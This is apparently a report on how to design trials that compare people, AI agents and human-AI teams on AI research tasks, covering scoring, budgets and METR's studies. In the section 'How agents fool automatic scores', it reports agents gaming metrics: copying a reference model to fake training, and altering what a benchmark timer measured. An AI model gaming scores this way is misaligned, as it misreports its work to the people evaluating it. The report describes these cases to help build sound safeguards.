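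If the tasks cover a share c of the hours spent on AI research, and the AI wins on a share p of those hours, then it wins on between cp and cp + (1 − c) of all the hours. This range is 1 − c wide whatever p is, so adding more tasks of the same kinds doesn't narrow it.

They reduce only sampling error, which is usually the smaller problem. If the 90% came from 36 wins on 40 equally weighted tasks, its 95% confidence interval would be about 77% to 96%. Including that uncertainty widens the overall range from 36–96% to about 31–98%.

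Weighting tasks by value instead of hours can widen the range further. The same tasks might cover 40% of the hours but only 25% of the value, because they leave out the big decisions. The AI's share of the value would then be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%.

The most reliable way to narrow the range is to add tasks from the missing categories. If the organiser adds tasks that represent another 30% of the hours, and the AI wins on half of those, the range becomes 51% to 81%. Even a rough test of deciding or coordinating therefore narrows the range more than another hundred coding tasks would.

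Ratings of real work are weaker evidence than trials, but they can cover activities that trials can't. Epoch AI rated each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement, and calls the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic has a similar index. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic put the share of its AI research led by its model Claude at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, as a coverage estimate should. But some of the ratings come from Claude itself. "Leading" also means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so an AI can lead a task and still do worse alone than with its supervisor.

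An organiser might use such ratings to assume that the AI wins on at most a fifth of the untested hours. The upper limit then drops from 96% to 48% (36 + 0.2 × 60). The narrower range comes almost entirely from the assumption, so the original range should appear next to it. Low use of AI in an activity doesn't justify the assumption by itself, because researchers may avoid using agents for it out of habit or company policy.

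Organisers can also test how well results carry over from one activity to another. They could use the AI's results on building tasks to predict its results on analysis tasks, then run the analysis tasks and compare the prediction with the actual results. If such predictions kept failing for activities that trials can test, there would be little reason to trust similar predictions about agenda-setting.

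### How the choice of tasks favours one arm

The calculation also assumes that the tasks resemble the rest of the 40% they represent, but they are usually easier to specify and score.

METR has documented how its own tasks differ from real ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% time horizon (the time people typically take on tasks that an AI completes half the time), lists the differences, and Witkin quotes them. Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource or a penalty for a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

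These conditions suit an agent working alone, because it can read the error message and try again, and a failed attempt wastes little time. When a mistake could ruin a week-long training run, an engineer who catches it before the run starts is much more valuable. Long and ambiguous tasks also give people more chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal.

METR scored its tasks of a minute or longer for "messiness", using 16 factors such as these. None of the models in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the paper's main result. The models are long out of date, so the figure doesn't tell us how well current agents would do, and messy tasks may also have been harder in other ways. But the figure shows how much a headline score can depend on the balance of tidy and messy tasks.

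Training adds to the problem. Developers reward models during training with the same kind of automatic scoring that trials use, so models get the most practice on the kinds of work that are easiest to include in a trial. Even if an agent has never seen the fine-tuning script, it may have practised on thousands of tasks where the goal is to reduce running time.

Studies with inside access have the same limitation. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1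 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that its relevance to messier work is unclear.

An organiser can measure part of this effect by giving some tasks in two versions. For example, participants given the tidy version might receive a fine-tuning script, a target and a program that checks their work, while those given the untidy version receive the whole code repository and a message from a colleague who thinks training has become too slow. If people improve on the AI's results a lot, but only in the untidy version, then tidying the task removed the part of the job that needed them.

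### Remembered answers and tasks that everyone can do

An AI may also do well because the answer was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's 2025 paper, have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions, and in another 10 the tasks were public. Publication makes a high score harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that a model memorised an answer.

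Suppose people and an agent, working separately, would each solve 50% of a set of new tasks, and a team of both would solve 60%. If the agent has memorised the answers to a third of the tasks, its score rises to 67% and the team's to 73%. The agent then appears to lead people by 17 points when it has no real advantage, and the team's lead over the agent alone falls from 10 points to under 7. Web access can inflate scores in any arm, since people can look up public solutions too.

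The safest way to avoid contamination is to use unpublished tasks created after the model's training data ends. Organisers who want to keep older public tasks can write new private ones of the same type and difficulty. If an agent scored much higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, and people did not, that would suggest contamination.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that nearly every attempt really does succeed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as AI improved. METR also dropped some flawed tasks when it revised the set. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, notes that METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress rose considerably with the revision. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's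 tests of cyber ability.

Replacing saturated tasks can make an improving AI appear to get worse if organisers leave the old tasks out of the coverage calculation. Suppose an AI wins 70 of a trial's 100 equally weighted tasks, and the organisers keep only the other 30 for the following year. A better AI that wins 10 of those 30 scores 33%, although its share of the original work has risen from 70% to 80%. Organisers should therefore keep the easy tasks in the coverage calculation and repeat a few each year as a check, but spend most of the budget on harder tasks from the same activities.

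### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI's records of its own research show how much results can vary with the type of task. The company published them on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a sequel to the September report with the same main title and the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. "Jagged" refers to uneven ability, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use it for models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

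In the basic method, described in the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures, for which OpenAI used an updated method.

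| Tasks given to agents | Estimated success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, 1 August to 18 October |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25%, 1 August to 18 October |

An organiser who drew tasks only from the last two rows could get almost any result in between. The average would be 36% if monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and 68% if it made up four fifths.

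Agents did far better at monitoring than at coding, even though coding has the most benchmarks and monitoring has very few. The tasks in the two rows may also differ in length and difficulty, and watching a run for problems is only part of supervising it. Still, AI is not necessarily weak at activities that have no benchmark, so organisers shouldn't assume that it would score zero on the untested 60%.

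These are records of ordinary work, with no random assignment and no comparison with people. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, says agents fail at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but that figure can include tasks that an agent finished with some human help. Such help was common earlier in the year. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

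OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of one kind of task and 10% of another, and neither rate changes. If the easier kind grows from 26% to 72% of the tasks, overall success rises from 23% to 46%, the same increase as in the first row. A shift that large seems unlikely, so changes in the tasks probably don't explain the whole increase. They could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because in September OpenAI found researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

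The uncertain outcomes matter for the same reason as the untested hours. If half of all tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The tasks without a clear outcome are unlikely to be a random half, because outcomes are hardest to judge when the goal was vague.

The evidence from OpenAI on choosing ideas comes from interviews. The Rundown AI reports that researchers criticised agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests people's advantage in ideas may be shrinking, but interviews can't show by how much.

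### Comparing safety research with capabilities research

To find out whether AI is speeding up capabilities research more than safety research, an organiser can run the same trial arms on both kinds of research and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. Usage data alone can't answer the question, because safety work can grow when more people do it, even if AI isn't doing more of it. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment work at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% from January to September. OpenAI linked the growth to new hires, staff moving into safety, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

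Safety research includes very different kinds of tasks. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a program can often check whether an attack worked. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and an explanation can look convincing and be wrong. An organiser will probably find that AI does well at safety research if the safety half consists of red-teaming, and that it does badly if that half consists of open questions in interpretability.

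Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks with a clear score and 40% of those without one, in both capabilities and safety research. If 80% of the capabilities tasks but only 30% of the safety tasks have a clear score, the AI will succeed at 72% of the capabilities tasks and 52% of the safety tasks. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of tasks that have a clear score.

The organiser can remove this problem by matching each capabilities task with a safety task that takes people about as long, is as easy to score, uses a similar codebase and is no more publicly available. The fine-tuning script could be paired with a task in which participants further train the same model to refuse dangerous requests without losing other abilities. A task of finding out why training suddenly failed could be paired with one of finding out why a model behaves differently when it seems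 to detect a test. In the example above, matched tasks would show no gap.

But the matched comparison shows only whether the subject itself makes a difference. If real safety research does contain more work without a clear score, AI will speed it up less, and a laboratory needs to know that. The organiser should therefore report both the matched comparison and one weighted by the hours each field actually spends on each kind of task. In the example, the 20-point gap in the weighted comparison is real only if the 80% and 30% describe the two fields accurately. Otherwise it results from how the tasks were selected.

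Some work, such as building software for running tests on models, belongs to both AI research and software engineering. People who haven't seen the results should classify the tasks, and borderline tasks should have their own category. Otherwise the organiser could change the result by moving a few engineering tasks between categories.

Researchers also need to choose the measure of progress in advance. If the AI's success rate rises from 40% to 60% on capabilities tasks and from 10% to 25% on safety tasks, capabilities research gains more percentage points (20 against 15), but success on safety tasks grows by a larger factor (2.5 against 1.5), so either field could appear to be ahead. Ordinary benchmarks can track the two fields with fewer resources than trials, but they depend just as much on the choice of tasks.

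## Scoring the work and setting fair budgets

Organisers have to decide before the trial how they will score the work and how much time and computing power each arm may use, because either decision can change which arm wins. Suppose an engineer cuts the fine-tuning script's running time from 100 minutes to 60. That may not be a good result if the organiser counts only times under 50 minutes as a success, or if the new code is too tangled for any colleague to accept. An agent may also have reached 60 minutes much sooner, or needed ten times as many graphics processors to do it.

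### Four ways to score an attempt

Most tests give everyone the same budget, such as eight hours, and compare the scores at the end. This works if everyone has stopped improving by then. Otherwise, the result depends partly on the deadline, because agents tend to improve quickly at first and people keep improving for longer. In a second note from July 2026, a catalogue of metrics for AI agents, METR mentions that a tight limit can usefully separate models that would all score near the maximum with a larger budget.

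Organisers can instead set a target score and measure how long each attempt takes to reach it. METR reported the result of its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 in this form, and hours saved are easier to understand than points gained. But some attempts never reach the target. Suppose five of ten engineers without AI reach it in four hours on average, and the other five still haven't reached it after eight. With AI, all ten reach it, in five hours on average. An organiser who averages only the successful attempts will conclude that AI slowed people down by an hour. Comparing the share of each arm that has reached the target after each hour avoids this mistake.

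If the target is so easy that the old model could already reach it, the trial will also miss most of the newer model's improvement. McFadyen and colleagues (2026), quoted by METR, found that newer models' gains come mainly from solving more tasks more reliably, and less from working more efficiently.

Pass-or-fail scoring suits tasks with a right answer but wastes information on other tasks. If the pass mark is a running time of 40 minutes, a script that takes 41 minutes and one that takes 95 both fail. Suppose that scripts from one arm take 60 minutes on average and those from the other take 50, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes in both. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 36 attempts per arm if the organiser compares the times, but about 82 if the organiser compares only the pass rates (9% and 25%).

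Pass rates also hide differences in reliability. A rise from 95% to 100% can be far more useful than a rise from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody has to check the work. One remedy in METR's catalogue is to count "nines" with the formula −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so 90% scores 1 and 99% scores 2.

Expert judgement can cover qualities that no program measures, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code or whether an explanation of a model's behaviour makes sense. It is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. They may also favour one arm if they know who did the work, so they should judge blind.

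### Putting different tasks on one scale

To average results over several tasks, organisers have to convert minutes, error rates and win rates to a common scale. A common method gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. For a running time, the formula is

normalised score = (starting time − achieved time) / (starting time − reference time)

If the script takes 100 minutes at the start and the reference solution takes 40, a version that takes 70 minutes scores 30/60 = 0.5. One that takes 30 minutes scores 1.17, and one that takes more than 100 gets a negative score.

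The average depends on how good each reference solution is. In this invented example, the reference time for script 1 stays at 40 minutes while the reference time for script 2 changes.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Script 1, reduced from 100 minutes to | 40 | 70 |
| Script 2, reduced from 100 minutes to | 90 | 80 |
| Average score if the script 2 reference is 90 minutes | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Average score if the script 2 reference is 60 minutes | 0.63 | 0.50 |

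The winner changes between the last two rows even though everyone's work is the same. A weak reference solution inflates the normalised scores for its task, so small gains there can outweigh large gains on other tasks. Organisers should put similar effort into every reference solution, finish them all before the trial and publish the raw results next to the normalised ones.

On an RE-Bench task with easy early gains, going from 0.4 to 0.8 is harder than going from 0 to 0.4. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview from December 2024, METR's Neev Parikh explained that the benchmark's designers included some easy early gains so that weaker attempts would not all score zero.

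### Code that passes its tests and fails review

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) compared an automatic score with expert judgement. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people had screened for unfair tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

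The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all 47 were already part of the software. METR treated this rate as a measure of noise in the reviews and divided the AI acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

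This doesn't mean that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their changes after feedback. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so "half" is not an estimate for today's agents.

The adjustment is rough as well. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. Still, other organisers should mix in work of known quality, because without the 47 human changes, METR would have blamed the agents for every rejection.

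In an earlier test with a similar result, METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without changes, because of problems such as missing tests or bad formatting.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects may reject valid solutions, because the tests were written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at 31 AI changes across 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem.

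### How agents fool automatic scores

Agents can also raise a score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. In an early case involving the RE-Bench version of the fine-tuning script, the scoring program checked that the trained model closely matched a reference model. One agent skipped the training, copied the reference model, and slightly changed a few of its numbers to imitate training. The Cognitive Revolution quotes the agent's written plan, which describes the copying as a way to "significantly reduce the runtime".

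Newer models have found subtler methods. In a 2026 test, experimenters asked Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to beat a record in the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one graphics processor. Each model made five runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). All three tried to change what the timer measured, Fable 5 most persistently.

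Fable 5's one good idea was to train on shrunken images at first and full-sized ones later. But it also prepared the training images before the timer started, whereas the original solution did this during the timed run. In its best run, it added an untimed 60-second pause so that the processor could cool down and run faster. In another, it repeatedly submitted nearly identical code to try to get a faster machine.

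The timer used during the runs showed a 22% improvement for Fable 5. The experimenters then removed the illegitimate changes from its best solution and ran it 200 times. Its time was 1.83 seconds, which beat the old record of 1.98 seconds by 7.6%, about a third of the apparent gain.

Much of the gaming began after Fable 5 had finished what it considered its legitimate work and the scaffold prompted it to keep going. Forcing an agent to use its whole budget may encourage gaming, so organisers could let every arm stop early.

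A score can also be too high without any cheating. Suppose an agent times 100 versions of the script, none of them faster than the original, and each measurement varies by about 1% from run to run. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5% faster by luck. People who try many versions have the same problem, but agents usually try more.

### Checking every arm in the same way

Hidden tests are the usual first safeguard. Participants can check their work on one set of tests, and the organisers score it on another. This stops people and agents from writing code that works only on the visible examples. Hidden tests wouldn't have stopped Fable 5's cooling pause, because the classifier did reach 94% accuracy.

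To prevent that kind of trick, the organisers have to control the measurement. METR did this for agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest to train a small language model, after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. According to METR's first July note, the agent can edit only one file. Protected programs time the run, check that the model starts untrained, and calculate its error from its raw predictions, so the agent's code can't report a false time or result.

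The organisers should then re-run the submitted work themselves on machines they choose, enough times to average out the noise. METR did at least 40 re-runs of each NanoGPT solution with claimed progress, and the apparent gains of two older models disappeared.

Reviewers also have to read the code. If there isn't enough money to inspect everything, they can read the best-scoring submissions and a random sample of the rest, using the same rule for every arm. Suppose 60% of the submissions in each arm pass the tests, and a fifth of those contain a fault that only a reader would notice. If reviewers inspect only the AI-only arm, its success rate falls to 48% while the human-only arm stays at 60%, a 12-point difference caused entirely by the inspection. Blind review helps too, provided that the organisers first remove obvious clues, such as the debugging files that METR deleted from the agents'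 work.

Human inspection creates a difficulty specific to three-arm trials. In the human-AI arm, an engineer may notice that the agent has moved work outside the timed part of the run and make it start again. In the AI-only arm, nobody notices until the organisers inspect the result. If they remove the trick and score what is left, they have done the engineer's job without counting the work, and the measured human contribution shrinks. If they give the whole submission a zero, they may hide a real improvement. They should report the score both ways, along with the hours they spent on repairs.

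### What equal resources can mean

No way of setting budgets is right for every purpose. RE-Bench gave people and agents the same clock time, which Parikh said was mostly because it was simpler. If METR had given them equal money instead, it would have wanted to vary spending on labour and computing separately.

| Equal amounts of | Useful to a laboratory that is short of | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
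| Clock time | Time before a deadline | Agents can run many copies at once |
| Active human hours | Researchers | The AI-only arm uses none |
| Tokens | Capacity to run models | People use none, and a token's price depends on the model |
| Computing for experiments | Processors | Ignores wages |
| Money | Funds | Depends on wages and prices, which change |

Suppose an engineer works alone for eight hours, costs $1,200 in wages and $50 in computing, and cuts the script's running time by 45%. An agent runs for the same eight hours, costs $200 in tokens and $1,800 in computing, and cuts it by 50%. The agent wins if both get the same amount of time. But by the time the agent had spent $1,250, as much as the engineer, it had cut the running time by only 40%, so the engineer wins on an equal budget. If the organiser leaves out computing costs, the agent wins again, because its tokens cost a sixth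 as much as the engineer's wages.

Computing for experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to 32 processors. METR prefers to count all costs in money, because a laboratory has to choose between spending on people and spending on agents. The result then depends on an assumed wage, so organisers should also publish the hours, tokens and processor time so that readers can apply their own prices.

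Clock time and active hours differ much more in human-AI arms. An engineer might spend two hours giving instructions and checking results while an agent works for fourteen. That is a quarter of a working day for the engineer, but the laboratory waits longer for the result than it would for a person working alone. Active hours are also hard to count when someone runs several agents at once.

The organiser also has to decide whether an agent may divide its budget among several attempts. *METR Updates & Research Directions*, an October 2024 talk (Barnes, 2024), compared using eight hours of processor time for one long run with splitting it into 16 half-hour attempts and counting only the best. The long run levelled off early, and splitting the time gave a much better result. This was fair for those tasks because the agents could see their scores and restart without doing any damage. Barnes doubted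 that most real work is like this. An agent that corrupts a shared database, for example, can't simply discard that attempt and start again.

### Spending curves and the expenditure horizon

An organiser who scores both people and agents at several dollar budgets doesn't have to decide which budget is fair. Agents' scores have typically risen quickly with spending and then flattened, while people's have risen more steadily, so people overtake agents at larger budgets.

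In its first July note, METR calls the budget at the crossing point the agent's expenditure horizon. The catalogue of metrics defines it more formally as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people, or sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}, where sup means the upper limit of the set.

Suppose people cut the script's running time by one percentage point for every $1,000, so s_H(x) = x/1,000. The agent has diminishing returns, with s_A(x) = 0.05√x.

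| Budget | Cut by people (points) | Cut by the agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $625 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| $2,500 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 5 |

The expenditure horizon is $2,500. Below that, the agent achieves more for the money, and above it people do.

A laboratory should stop spending on the agent at $625, before reaching the horizon, and switch to people, if the agent's work hasn't made further improvements harder for them to find. Beyond $625, each extra dollar buys less from the agent than from people. People would have needed $1,250 to achieve the 1.25 points that the agent achieves for $625, so the laboratory saves $625. This saving, which METR discusses as an alternative metric, reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but METR finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

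The horizon is also sensitive to the estimate of human costs. If people in the example need $2,000 per point instead of $1,000, the crossing point moves from $2,500 to $10,000, even though the agent hasn't improved. Comparisons between agents on the same task are more reliable, because all the agents are measured against the same human curve.

The metric suits problems with a clear numerical goal and fairly steady progress, rather than work that makes no progress for months and then has a breakthrough. It also stops working if agents beat people at every budget, because the curves never cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score. If people need $5,000 and the agent needs $500, the agent is ten times cheaper.

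To measure the curves, organisers should tell participants and agents their budget at the start and, if they have the resources, run separate attempts for each budget. Reading off the score at each hour of one long attempt is less accurate. A person who expects to have a week will spend the first day differently from someone who has only that day, so the first day of a long attempt understates what people can do in one day.

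A three-arm trial needs a third curve, s_T(x), for people working with AI. METR draws a hypothetical one but has not measured it. The budget x should include wages as well as tokens and compute. The human contribution at a given budget is then s_T(x) − s_A(x), which compares the team with an agent run on the same total budget, including the money the team would spend on wages. This difference could be negative at $100, which pays for less than an hour of an engineer's time, and large at $10,000.

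### How the budget decided the ranking in RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, is the best-known historical example of curves that cross. Its seven tasks had three kinds of goal:

- **Speed:** write faster low-level code for a graphics processor, or speed up a fine-tuning script.
- **Prediction error:** use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model, build a language model without using division or exponentiation, or repair a model whose table of word representations has been scrambled.
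- **Win rate:** train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions better, or build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems.

The experts came from METR's professional network, leading PhD programmes and the later stages of METR's hiring process. METR gave them tasks that suited their experience, and most did only one. They had eight hours and the same computing resources as the agents. They could also use the internet and language models, so they weren't a strict human-only arm.

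Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) summarises how the ranking changed with the time budget.

| Time budget | Result | Source of the human score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts | The first two hours of each attempt |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead | Whole attempts |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the agents | The best of four experts' attempts |

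The experts made little progress in the first two hours because they were reading the code and learning about the problem, while agents could produce a working improvement within minutes. The two-hour result is therefore weak evidence of how agents compare with a researcher who already knows the code.

The 32-hour result has a different weakness, because no expert worked for 32 hours. METR repeatedly drew four eight-hour attempts at random, kept the best score from each draw and averaged those scores. A laboratory could get the same benefit by hiring four experts for a day and using the best solution. One person working for four days might do better by building on the first day's work, or worse by sticking with a bad idea. The agents' scores at longer budgets also came from choosing the best of several separate runs.

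Giving experts and agents equal budgets in dollars would have changed the comparison again. According to The Cognitive Revolution, an eight-hour agent run used $123 of tokens on average, about a fifteenth of an expert's pay for the same time. METR could therefore have bought tokens for about 15 runs with one expert's pay, although those runs would also have used 15 times as much processor time.

Results also varied by task, which the averages don't show. On the low-level code task, OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher than every other participant, human or AI.

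Newer models have long since overtaken the agents in these results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's later records, reports success rates on the seven tasks of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6, and several newer models have followed. These pass-or-fail rates can't be compared directly with the normalised scores from 2024. A rate of 97% also leaves little room to measure further progress on the pass-or-fail version, although METR designed the tasks so that even very good solutions could be improved.

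## Recruiting people, assigning tasks and analysing the data

Anyone planning a three-arm trial can learn from METR's two trials of software developers working with and without AI. Neither had an AI-only arm, and both covered open-source software instead of AI research, but they involved the same choices about how to recruit people, assign tasks and analyse the data.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers through METR's professional network and by contacting active contributors to popular projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

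Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Defining the tasks before the toss kept developers from choosing bigger ones when they had AI. Of the 246 tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. On the AI tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

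The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR sometimes rounds the figure to 20%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%. The developers judged how long tasks would take reasonably well, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged AI's effect on those times, so surveying them would have suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown.

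The 19% slowdown also depends on an adjustment. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks were slightly harder by chance. Becker and colleagues could correct for this only because they had collected the forecasts before randomly assigning the tasks.

They then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to overuse it. The developers also knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked undocumented knowledge that the developers had. Cheating was an unlikely cause because there were only three cases in 54 screen recordings. The trial was too small to confirm any single explanation.

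The forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much the result might differ with other developers and projects. One trial can't show this, so the post borrows estimates of how much results vary between trials in medicine and economics. With the variation typical of economics, the average effect of AI could plausibly range from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase. The estimated probability of a slowdown is 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. Most of the width of the range for the average effect comes from the borrowed estimates, not METR's data. But applying METR's range of 2% to 39% to developers in general assumes that results don't vary between trials at all, which is harder to defend than using the borrowed estimates.

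### Why METR stopped trusting the follow-up

The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They brought more than 800 tasks, and METR paid them $50 an hour. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
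| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so they don't establish a speed-up alone. METR still thinks that AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates suggest. The trial was missing developers who refused to work without AI and some of the tasks that AI helps with most. Among the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

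If 100 tasks would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. If developers hold back 30 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving will be only 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it was. People running agents could record too much or too little time, depending on whether they counted unrelated work they did while waiting. Some developers said the finished work differed too, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the same amount of time didn't always produce the same output.

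METR thinks the study lost people and tasks mainly because developers expected more from AI, and less because of the lower pay. If so, raising pay back to $150 would bring back only some of the missing developers.

The returning developers provide the closest thing to a comparison over time. They took 0.82 times as long with AI as without it, compared with 1.19 times for the whole first group, a 31% fall in the ratio. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 5% to 50% for that fall. They aren't quite independent, because ten people contributed to both. The tasks, tools and pay also changed. METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

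Besides the shorter trials and fixed tasks described earlier, METR is considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. This stops developers from sorting their tasks, but it detects effects less reliably and makes recruitment harder, because anyone who joins risks losing AI throughout. METR's other options are records of real AI use, better questionnaires, and tests of agents working alone. METR chose fixed tasks for its November pilot. These also allow an AI-only arm, which would have been much harder with tasks that developers chose from their own projects.

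### Defining the skill level and finding the people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that organisers describe participants by both their expertise in the field and their skill with AI. The two can differ a lot. In METR's first trial, every participant was an expert programmer and 93% had used a language model before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

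Job titles don't reliably indicate either kind of skill. A "research engineer" may have trained large models for years or may mostly build dashboards. For the fine-tuning script, an organiser could recruit only people who have trained a language model and fixed a slow training run, and give them an hour-long test on a different script. Participants must take the test before they are assigned to an arm, so that the assignment can't affect their scores.

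To save money, organisers tend to recruit whoever is available. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Organisers of an AI research trial will be similarly tempted to recruit PhD students, who may know the methods well but have never worked in a company's codebase. Using PhD students is acceptable if the organisers report the result as one about PhD students.

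Researchers should also report how many people refused to take part, and why. In METR's follow-up, the refusals were the best clue to the direction of the bias. The guidelines suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study, for fairness, but this gives engineers who already use AI all day little reason to take part.

### Training people on the tools

A person who has never directed an agent may benefit little from using one on the first day. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to show almost no benefit from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

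A trial in biology had this problem on a larger scale. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet during eight weeks of laboratory work. The tasks were basic steps in procedures such as rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. AI seemed to help with individual steps but made no significant difference to whether participants completed all three core tasks. One of the trial's organisers writes in a METR post about its lessons that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed.

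So the trial measured the combination of the models and the participants' skill at using them. This is the right measure of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025, but it may underestimate what they could do after a few years of practice. Paskov and colleagues found that people often confuse the two questions. An organiser should choose one before deciding how much training to give.

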